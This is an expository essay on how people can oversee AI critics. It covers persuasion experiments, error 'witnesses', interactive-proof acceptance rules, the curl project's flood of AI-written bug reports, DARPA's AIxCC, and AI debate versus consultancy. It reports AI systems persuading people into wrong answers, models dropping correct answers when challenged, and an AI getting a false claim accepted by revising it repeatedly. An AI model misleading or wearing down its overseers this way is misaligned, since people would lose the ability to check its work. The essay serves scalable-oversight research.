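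Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, dislike calling someone a liar and overestimate their own ability to spot lies. The first two explanations may not apply to a sales report, but the third probably does. The analyst has another reason to resist, because the AI is criticising her own work and she decides whether the criticism is right. The lie detector also gave no reasons for its verdicts, whereas an AI critic usually gives some.

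In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people were much more likely to correct a mistake when the AI gave reasons. Among people who had been confidently wrong and received no feedback, 75% kept their wrong answer when the AI displayed the correct answer without any argument, but only 19% did when the AI argued for the correct answer in a conversation. In the experiment with GPT-5, 22% of people who started with a wrong answer still kept it after hearing a correct explanation.

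People can also miss good advice by never asking for it. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the chatbot would have given the correct answer. Most of those errors came from people who hadn't opened the chat, since those who did followed correct answers 92.7% of the time.

### Knowing the answer is different from spotting the error

A person and an AI can do well together even if the person can't recognise the AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that this partly explains why, in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. The result was encouraging for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

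Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages per question when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Longer conversations may also have been about harder questions, so talking to the model didn't necessarily make people do worse. The pattern didn't appear on a second test, about long stories, where people didn't have time to read the whole story and so would seldom have known the answer themselves.

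Answering the questions one knows and copying the AI on the rest can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions with four options each and guesses the others. She gets about 55 right. An AI gets 70 right, and does equally well on the questions she knows and those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the AI on the other 60, she gets 82 right, which is better than either alone. But she has accepted all 18 of the AI's mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer. If a better AI also knows the answers to her 40 questions, her contribution no longer improves the score.

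If the analyst judged an AI critic's objections the same way, she would reject those that contradict what she already knows and uphold the rest. She would reject the false objection about new sites if she remembered that no sites had opened, but otherwise she would uphold it without checking the list.

Looking things up doesn't always help, though. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers estimated which of two answers was correct, read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched the question online. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them test its claims, but this gave no overall advantage.

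The researchers link this to confirmation bias. A person who starts from the AI's answer may search for the terms it used and stop when something seems to fit. If the analyst searched online for whether new sites raise a branch's sales, she would find plenty of support for the AI's false objection, but she wouldn't learn whether any of her branches had opened a new site.

### Feedback helps people judge the critic

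Showing people when an unreliable AI has been wrong is the clearest way to reduce their trust in it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them, and half the participants learned the correct answer after each one. The table shows how many people then gave up a correct answer they had been very confident about.

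| How the AI disagreed | After being right four times | After being wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Answer displayed without reasons, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Answer displayed without reasons, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. With feedback, people became much harder to mislead after the AI had made four errors. But when feedback confirmed that the AI had been right four times, 67% of people believed it when it was wrong, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. Jones and colleagues emphasise that trust in AI starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained, but this comparison suggests that a good record can also make people more likely to believe an AI's next mistake. Each group had only about 50 people, and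 the researchers had not planned this comparison.

People also can't use a track record to determine whether the current objection is sound. In the first experiment, everyone received feedback, and the last conversation was about a question they had little confidence about. The AI persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

Without feedback, people often resisted false arguments about things they felt sure of, but they didn't become more suspicious of the AI in later conversations. Even confirmed errors had a limited effect when people were unsure of the answer. After four such errors, the AI still persuaded 61% of people in the first experiment, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards.

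Most decisions don't provide such quick and certain feedback. The analyst could create some by giving the AI critic an old report whose faults she already knows. She would learn how cautious to be with its objections in general, but she would still have to check each new one.

### Money, reasons and pauses for thought

Feedback may work better if people also have a reason to care about the result. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of winning more in a lottery, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

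The researchers tested money and feedback only together, so either one could have been responsible for the effect. The combination also raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle that people worked on without the chatbot, which suggests that they thought harder in general.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money more directly, paying 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one. In one experiment, this raised accuracy among people who could consult the AI from 10% to 17%, still well below the 28% among people with neither AI nor payments. When the researchers reminded people with AI access of the payments before each question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people with the same payments and no AI.

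Explanations make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. In the early rounds of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, among people who received no feedback, AI arguments in conversation persuaded 81% of those who had been wrong to switch to the right answer, and 48% of those who had been right to switch to a wrong one. When the AI displayed an answer without reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. If half of people's initial answers had been right, about two thirds would have been right after the conversations, and slightly fewer than half after the answers without reasons.

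So an AI critic should probably still give reasons, even though they make its unsound objections more convincing. But the benefit is uncertain because it barely appeared in people's first conversations, where the AI persuaded 65% of people when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, and it was small on the last question in the other experiments.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. For example, an interface might require them to write down their own answer first. Jones and colleagues required this and also asked people to give a reason for their final answer, yet many people still accepted false arguments. These steps are clearly not enough by themselves. They may have helped, but everyone had to complete them, so there was no comparison group. The research questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment served a similar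 purpose but did not help, perhaps because people could look for answers that supported what the AI had already told them.

Shaw and Nave, and Jones and colleagues, both found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to go along with an AI when it was wrong or argued against them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion. But very few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so this is weak evidence about professionals. The programmers who filtered out many of CriticGPT's invented bugs had the code in front of them, so they could check whether a bug existed instead of judging how convincing the comment sounded.

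## What must be shown before an objection or a claim is accepted?

People reading an AI's objection to an argument often have only the AI's explanation to go on. They can also ask for evidence they can check themselves, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an entry in a record.

One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, even after many successful tests. In a well-known example from number theory, the expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Those 40 successes don't prove that it always gives a prime, and at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Finding this counterexample takes some work or insight, but checking it takes only one multiplication.

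### Three kinds of objection and three rulings

A reader who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is valid may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the previous one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to compare AI models on mathematics that people may be unable to check in full. It defines a witness as something that certifies an error and that a verifier can check using only a short part of the answer.

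They distinguish three kinds of objection, each with its own kind of witness. The last column applies them to the analyst's sales report.

| Objection | What the AI alleges | What it must supply | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect | The answer contains a specific error | A counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction | The memo showing that head office chose branches that were already growing |
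| Ill-posed | The question has no single answer | For instance, two readings that lead to different answers | "Worked" could mean that the training raised sales, or that it earned more than it cost |
| Too obscure to check | A missing step or definition makes checking impractical | The exact place where the gap is | The report gives average growth but doesn't list the branches behind it |

After upholding an objection, the analyst's next step depends on the kind of objection. She has to correct an error, and she has to reword an ill-posed question before anyone can answer it. If her report is too obscure, she can add the list of branches, and her conclusion may still be right. Marro and colleagues count obscurity against an answer, just as they do an error. That makes sense in a test, where the model had a chance to explain its answer, but a gap in the analyst's report doesn't prove that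 she was wrong.

Objections that something is missing are harder to confirm from a short excerpt, because the missing material may be elsewhere. When Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the air pollution paper lacked a correction, a few lines were enough to show that it was wrong, but no single passage could have shown that it was right. An AI critic that raises this kind of objection should list where it looked.

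The verifier has limited effort to spend and rules the objection upheld, rejected or unresolved. Marro and colleagues also record the reason. They reject an objection if the alleged fault isn't there, if it concerns only notation or presentation, or if the answer is faulty for a different reason. Under these rules the analyst would reject the false objection that head office picked the weakest branches, but her comparison could still be faulty.

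A critique that contains several allegations is upheld if at least one of them identifies a real error. That is enough to decide which model wins a round, but someone editing a report needs a separate ruling on each allegation. Otherwise, she may fix the real error and also change something that was right.

### Surviving criticism

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote and answered its own questions in 44 areas of mathematics. A question stayed in the test only if the other models could not show a fault in it or in its writer's answer. The other models then answered the question, and its writer either accepted each answer or objected to it. After an objection, the writer and the answering model could argue for up to five turns each before the remaining models voted. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics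 or computer science decided.

The models objected to about 620 of 1,819 answers. The AI judges unanimously upheld 566 of these objections, unanimously rejected 10 and passed the other 44 to people. People ruled on 186 disputes in total, including those from preliminary experiments, and labelling took about 90 hours. If the 90 hours cover all 186 disputes, each took about half an hour, so checking even one short passage can be slow.

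One disputed answer gave a correct formula but called the result the trace norm, when it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. A reader can settle this by looking up the two definitions, since the trace norm adds up absolute values and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm adds up squares. The model that wrote the answer conceded, and most of the AI judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 ruled for the answer but wrote that the objection was valid.

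The researchers had told the AI judges to treat a concession as confirmation of the objection. This is risky because Huang and Zhang found that some models give up correct answers when anyone disputes them. The evidence for the objection is therefore the two definitions rather than the concession.

Marro and colleagues call an answer critique-resilient if no critic produces a witness of failure that the verifier upholds within the available effort. They stress that this depends on the critics, the verifier and the effort available, and that a stronger critic might later find a fault. An upheld witness is much stronger evidence than the absence of one, and it proves the answer wrong if the verifier never upholds an invalid witness. People don't automatically meet that condition, and someone who merely finds the AI's explanation convincing has not verified it.

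Some wrong answers survived. The researchers had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any in the test, compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, and two incompatible answers can't both be right. Among pairs of answers from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. That may be true, but strong models that make the same mistake would also give compatible answers.

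GPT-5.4 also agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, including 95% of those from GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of questions correctly. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. Judging by the accompanying scores, the comparison included no answers that both GPT-5.4 and the critic considered correct, so these figures seem to measure how often the objections were sound. They don't measure how many errors the critics missed.

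The ranking of the models barely changed when weak models replaced people as the final judges, but people had decided only a few dozen of the 1,897 results used in the ranking. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI critics can often back up their objections in mathematics than that weak judges can settle the hard disputes.

### Security reports

A security report is an objection to somebody's code, and the code's maintainers have to check whether the objection is sound. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for such reports in April 2019. They later received so many worthless AI-written reports that dealing with them became a serious burden.

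Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, first tried to control the people sending the reports. He made them declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

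*curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision, also quotes an account that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted bug reports that had led to corrections. Asking people whether they used AI is therefore a poor way to tell whether a report is sound, even if they answer honestly. Ending the payments gives people less reason to submit false reports, but it also removes the reward for good ones.

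DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a different rule in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counts something as a vulnerability only if it allows a crash through a test harness, a small program that feeds data into the software. To get credit for finding one, a system had to supply a "proof of vulnerability", which Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as input data that reproduces the crash. The organisers' software checked that each submission was complete and then tested it, and an audit took place after the round.

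Unlike a list of known faults, this rule also covers flaws that nobody knew about. The organisers planted flaws, but the real software could also contain others, and a system could score for one of those as long as its input caused a crash.

In some challenges, a flaw counted only if a particular change to the code had introduced or exposed it, so the crash had to be possible after the change but not before it. This rule excludes real flaws that are irrelevant to whether the change is safe. The analyst could apply the same idea when an AI objects that her revised report contains a mistake, by checking whether the mistake was already in the previous version.

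When a report includes an input meant to trigger the alleged flaw, maintainers also spend less time on false alarms, because they can run the input instead of reading an explanation and searching the code. If that takes a few seconds of computer time, they can tolerate a reporter whose objections are often wrong. They still have to decide how serious the flaw is, since a crash doesn't show that an attacker could do any damage.

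The rule also excludes real faults. A flaw that lets a stranger read someone's private files may never crash the program, unless the testing tools deliberately stop it when that happens. MeriTalk reports that teams in the final identified 77% of vulnerabilities, up from 37% in the semifinal. AI systems can therefore often produce the required evidence, but these figures don't measure how many real flaws fell outside the definition. DARPA also gave the systems written descriptions of possible vulnerabilities, which it treated as claims to test rather than as proof, and scored the systems on judging whether the descriptions were correct.

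### Questioning a claim the person could not produce

Usually no short piece of evidence can show that nothing is wrong, the way a witness can show an error. After upholding the selection objection, the analyst faces this problem when she asks the AI for a better comparison. Suppose it matches each of 20 trained branches with an untrained one and claims that the two branches in every pair were growing at about the same rate before the training. She has to decide whether to accept the matching, which she could not have done herself.

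Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how much checking would justify accepting such a claim. They start from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a verifier questions a more powerful but untrusted prover. They replace the classical verifier, an algorithm that carries out every check correctly, with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

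In the main example, an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser sees that a speaker, Lee, is giving a keynote and sitting on a panel, and asks whether Lee can attend both. The AI has to show her both entries. If the panel starts at 10:15 and the keynote doesn't finish until 10:30, the claim is false, whatever explanation the AI gives. If the times don't overlap, the organiser has learned that these two sessions don't conflict, but little about the rest of the schedule.

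A passed check counts as evidence for the whole claim only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, however the AI answers. The organiser can ensure this by listing every requirement before the conversation starts and then drawing one at random to check. Asking "are you sure?" doesn't work, because nobody knows how often an AI defending a false claim would back down. Clarifying questions may help the organiser decide where to look, but they don't count as evidence either.

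### The acceptance rule

The rule needs two bounds on each check. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

This working bound allows for the worst case, in which every mistake by the person lets a false claim pass.

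She also chooses δ, the highest probability she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of the working bound. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. She rejects it as soon as a check fails or the rounds she allowed in advance run out.

Suppose a correctly executed check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), and she carries out 90% of checks correctly (c = 0.9). The working bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With δ = 0.05, the evidence must reach 20. The table compares her with someone who never makes a mistake.

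| Checks passed | Evidence if 90% of checks are correct | Evidence if all checks are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 32 |
| 6 | 36.1 | already accepted |

She needs six passes, since five leave her just short of 20. The perfect checker needs five.

This works for much the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/0.55 with probability at most 0.55 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so on average the evidence doesn't grow. It starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the average would exceed 1. This holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far.

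The guarantee is weaker for true claims. A true claim can be rejected because the AI doesn't supply the material needed for a check, or because the person makes a mistake. If the AI answers adequately 98% of the time, the guaranteed probability of a true claim getting through one round is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. For six rounds it is 0.882⁶, or about 47%, so the analyst might reject more than half of the true claims she reviews. The actual acceptance rate could be higher, because the guarantee counts every inadequate answer or mistaken check as a rejection.

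Extra rounds of checking make this worse, because each one gives a true claim, as well as a false one, another chance to fail. More accurate checking helps the analyst both reject false claims and accept true ones. If she carried out 99% of checks correctly, she would need only five passes, and the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim would rise to about 86%. She would gain more from a tool that displays the two relevant records side by side than from a longer conversation.

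Zhang and colleagues use the term "effective region" for the review lengths that keep both false acceptances and false rejections within target. In one illustration, a check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the person starts at 98.5% reliability and becomes slightly less reliable each round. If the targets are at most 10% false acceptances and at most 20% false rejections, any fixed length from 2 to 11 rounds meets both. With the analyst's original numbers, no length would meet both.

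The probability that an accepted claim is true depends partly on how many of the AI's claims are true, so an evidence value of 20 doesn't mean that a claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Under the six-check rule, the analyst might accept 47 of the true claims and up to about 25 of the 900 false ones. About a third of the claims she accepted could then be false, even though she accepted fewer than 3% of the false claims.

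### Random samples and complete checks

Random checking is a poor choice in cases like the 20 matched branches. If one pair doesn't match, a random draw has a 1 in 20 chance of selecting it, so q is 0.95. Even someone who never makes a mistake would need 59 passes to accept the claim with δ = 0.05. She would check some pairs several times and might still miss the mismatch. Checking each of the 20 pairs once takes about a third of the work and, if she makes no mistakes, establishes whether they all match.

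The schedule has the same problem on a larger scale. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements: one for the availability of each session's speakers and room, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions that could clash. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 random passes. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking all 100 requirements once would be better, although mistakes in that review would need their own analysis.

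Random checks work better when a false claim has many faults. If the analyst knew that a bad matching would get at least 5 of the 20 pairs wrong, 11 passes would be enough. But she would need a reason to believe that. The assumption would be false if the AI had made only one careless mistake.

For some tasks, a check can make a single fault show up in many places. Zhang and colleagues use one that the mathematician Rusins Freivalds devised for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An AI claims that A multiplied by B gives C. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of C and adds up the columns that come up heads. She can easily calculate the true product's total for those columns by adding up the same columns of B and multiplying A by the result. If the two totals differ, C is wrong.

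Suppose C contains an error in its third column. The totals can't match both with and without that column, however the other coins land, because the error changes only one of the totals. So the verifier catches the mistake with probability at least one half, however large the grid is. This real task has q = 0.5, as in the first worked example.

Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with a full multiplication of two 20 by 20 grids, using the same calculating tool for both. Under their assumptions about human performance, the full multiplication could let through up to 6.2% of false products, while the five smaller checks would let through at most 3.3%. But when they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, its maximum fell to 3.4%. The comparison shows that smaller checks can help, but it doesn't establish that they would help an actual person.

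The organiser may also want to follow up a suspicion. Zhang and colleagues allow this if she fixes in advance the probability that each question will be a random check and the AI can't tell which questions are random. Her other questions can then respond to anything the AI has written. Each pass provides less evidence this way, so if only a fifth of the questions about the schedule are random, she needs 1,663 passes. If she already suspects a particular clash, she should check it directly, because one confirmed clash is a witness and ends the review.

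### What the numbers take for granted

These guarantees depend on q and c, and each task needs its own justification for both. The structure of a task can supply q, as it does for the complete list of pairs. Finding c is harder because an average success rate isn't enough. The bound must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the AI gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Nobody has established such a bound for people reviewing AI output in this way. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues paired one AI with another and had no human participants.

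The rule also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If a check fails and the AI revises the matching, the analyst has to start again with the evidence at 1. Even then, if she reviews 20 false versions and has an independent 5% chance of accepting each, she has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. An AI can therefore get a false claim accepted by revising it repeatedly, without defending any version especially well.

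Finally, the checks test only the claim as written. All 20 pairs may match in the records, but the records may be wrong. Even if the records are right, matching growth rates don't prove that the training raised sales, because the trained branches could also have cut their prices. The analyst would then have accepted a true claim about the matching without being able to answer the board's question.

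### When there is no witness

Many objections can't come with a witness. Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics and leave open whether their method could work for ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and tasks where the evidence is unavailable. An AI critic can still help in these cases, but the person has to ask for weaker evidence and give it less weight.

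Suppose an AI objects that the history professor's assessment of Jefferson gives slavery too little weight. The professor can demand quotations from the assessment and from any historian whose view the AI invokes, with enough detail to find them. She can then check whether the AI has invented a source or misrepresented an argument. The quotations might establish that slavery gets two paragraphs in a 40-page assessment, but not that two paragraphs are too few.

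She can also ask the AI to state the assumption behind its judgement. Two paragraphs may be far too few for an assessment of Jefferson's whole life, but enough for an assessment of his foreign policy alone. The professor knows which she meant to write. If she and the AI disagree about how much a moral failing should count against political achievements, stating the assumption won't settle the matter, but it will show her what she has to decide.

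A forecast's assumptions are often easier to check than the prediction itself. Suppose the analyst predicts that extending the training to every branch will raise sales by 3%, and the AI objects that this is too optimistic. No record can yet prove either right. But the AI can point out that her calculation assumes the remaining branches will respond as strongly as the first ones. She can confirm this in her spreadsheet, then recalculate the forecast with a response half as strong. This gives her a sound objection to the forecast's certainty, even if 3% turns out to be correct.

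The AI should also turn its objection into a prediction that could fail. For example, it could predict that the next ten branches to receive the training will grow no faster over two quarters than similar untrained branches. That prediction specifies a group, a measure and a deadline, whereas "sales may disappoint" would fit almost any result. The company could train those ten branches first and postpone the larger decision. A single result may still prove little, because if the AI gives its prediction a 70% chance, it expects such predictions to fail three times in ten. Judging its forecasts therefore takes a series of them.

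Objections to how a question is framed sometimes do have a witness. If the training raised profits by £200,000 before its own cost of £300,000, it "worked" in one sense and lost money in another. The AI can point to these two readings and their figures to show that the analyst must say which question she is answering. But if the AI objects that the company should be asking why so many staff leave, there may be no such contradiction to point to. The analyst can ask which decision the new question would change and what the AI assumes about staff turnover, but whether the question deserves the board's time is still a matter of judgement.

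A review that considered only objections with a witness would favour faults that are easy to prove, much as DARPA's definition favours flaws that cause crashes. The AI might supply strong evidence that ten figures in an appendix are wrong, but none for its doubt about the main argument. A missing witness is a reason to leave an objection unresolved rather than uphold it, but it isn't evidence that the objection is unsound.

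## Does a second AI help the person judge the first?

When an AI objects to the analyst's report, she can ask a second AI to defend her conclusion. If the first AI claims that two of the trained branches opened new sites, the second has a reason to find the property department's list and quote it. If the first objects that head office picked branches that were already growing, and the second denies this, the first has a reason to produce the memo. Instead of working out where to look, the analyst only has to read a list or a memo and decide which AI it supports.

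However, the second AI will defend her conclusion, right or wrong, because she told it to. She therefore learns nothing from its disagreement with an objection unless the AI gives evidence.

### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debates, in the hope that people could then supervise systems more capable than themselves. A debate has four steps:

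1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each gives its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the AI that provided the most true and useful information.

When two AIs debate in front of a human judge, only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, rather than compare beaches, temperatures and prices.

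The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

In theory, a debate can settle some questions that no short piece of evidence could settle. Suppose an AI claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Nobody could refute the total by checking one number. But a second AI can ask the first for a separate count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the second AI points out which. They divide that half again, and after about 20 divisions a single number remains. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check whether one number is prime.

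Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem in which the judge is a fast but limited algorithm. If one AI supplies witnesses, the judge can settle problems in the class NP. If two AIs debate perfectly, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which includes NP and is probably much larger. But perfect debate requires the second AI to always know which count is false. If both AIs have the same wrong list of primes, neither will object to the error.

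Consultancy came after debate, as a comparison for it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a single consultant argues for one of two answers, chosen at random, and so is right half the time. The judge asks questions, stops when ready and picks an answer. An AI critic told to make the best case against a conclusion is much like a consultant.

### Judges who start without an opinion

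Michael and colleagues tested both formats with people in every role. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through, so they didn't control the comparison perfectly.

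In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round or just after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In 46%, the debater with the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or passage. Practice could reduce both problems. But in 52% of the errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant would probably be better at that.

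In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, Bowman (2023) said that after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Even if one debater has argued much better, he wants judges to stay at 50–50 when neither has made a complete case, which is the same as marking an objection unresolved.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Later models did better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024).

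In both of these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested mathematics, coding and logic, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate in those tests didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had extra information. The comparison with the judge answering alone matters more to the analyst, because she can read the records herself and doesn't have to choose between a debate and a consultant who is wrong half the time.

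### Judges who already have an opinion

The analyst also starts with a conclusion, unlike people judging a story they haven't read. Rahman and colleagues studied this situation with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds. All the AIs were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

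Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The advantage came mainly from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, but the difference was not significant.

In about half of the consultancies, the AI argued against the person's first answer, as an AI critic does. The table compares those sessions with the debates for people with mainstream views. The debate figures are calculated from the published percentages.

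| Change to the first answer | One AI argued against it | Two AIs debated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer corrected | 77.5% | 43% |
| Right answer abandoned | 60.5% | 13% |

People were less willing to change their minds when an AI argued each side, but this protected far more right answers than wrong ones. If someone upheld sound and unsound objections at these rates, a lone AI critic would need about 44% of its objections to be sound to avoid adding errors, compared with about 24% in a debate. These figures are rough because a lone AI argued correctly against a mainstream judge in only 40 sessions.

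People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 507 people across them, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Some participants, for example, initially believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

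The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so its rise is less impressive than it looks. In another condition, people read a debate and then answered a question about a related point. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Debate helped people abandon false beliefs, but they were still far from reliable. Small groups that read a debate and then voted, with confident members' votes counting more, scored 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again didn't help.

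Researchers don't know whether debate will work better or worse as AIs become more persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink, but they studied a single AI with no opponent. Michael and colleagues found that more skilled debaters made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, which suggests that an opponent becomes more useful as the arguments improve.

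Using a second AI to expose the first one's errors assumes that the second can detect them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive to an AI judge when they argued for what they already believed. If two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy assigned to argue for the truth may therefore be less persuasive.

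### When both AIs make the same mistake

Companies train their models on similar data, so models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on three collections of results. In one, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing at random would match a third of the time when both were wrong. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer keys may partly explain why accurate models agreed more, since they would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

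In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so the vote was less accurate than that model alone.

Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered graduate-level science questions five times each. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every answer from one with every answer from the other to the same question, leaving out cases where both were right. The two models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of the remaining comparisons, depending on the pair.

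In the earlier example, a report makes 100 claims, 10 of them flawed. The AI critic raises 8 sound objections and 9 unsound ones, so 47% of its objections are sound. Suppose the analyst asks a second AI about each of the 17 objections, and it agrees with 80% of the sound ones. How much its agreement helps the analyst depends on how often it agrees with the unsound ones.

| Unsound objections the second AI agrees with | Share sound when both agree | Share sound when the second disagrees | Errors left if she accepts every objection both support |
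| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (independent errors) | 88% | 16% | 4.5 |
| 50% (partly shared errors) | 59% | 26% | 8.1 |
| 80% (no ability to tell them apart) | 47% | 47% | 10.8 |

When the two AIs' errors are independent, using the second AI helps about as much as the careful person's own check of every objection, which left 4.6 errors. In the bottom row, the second AI's agreement adds no information. The person can't tell which row applies from how confidently the two AIs agree.

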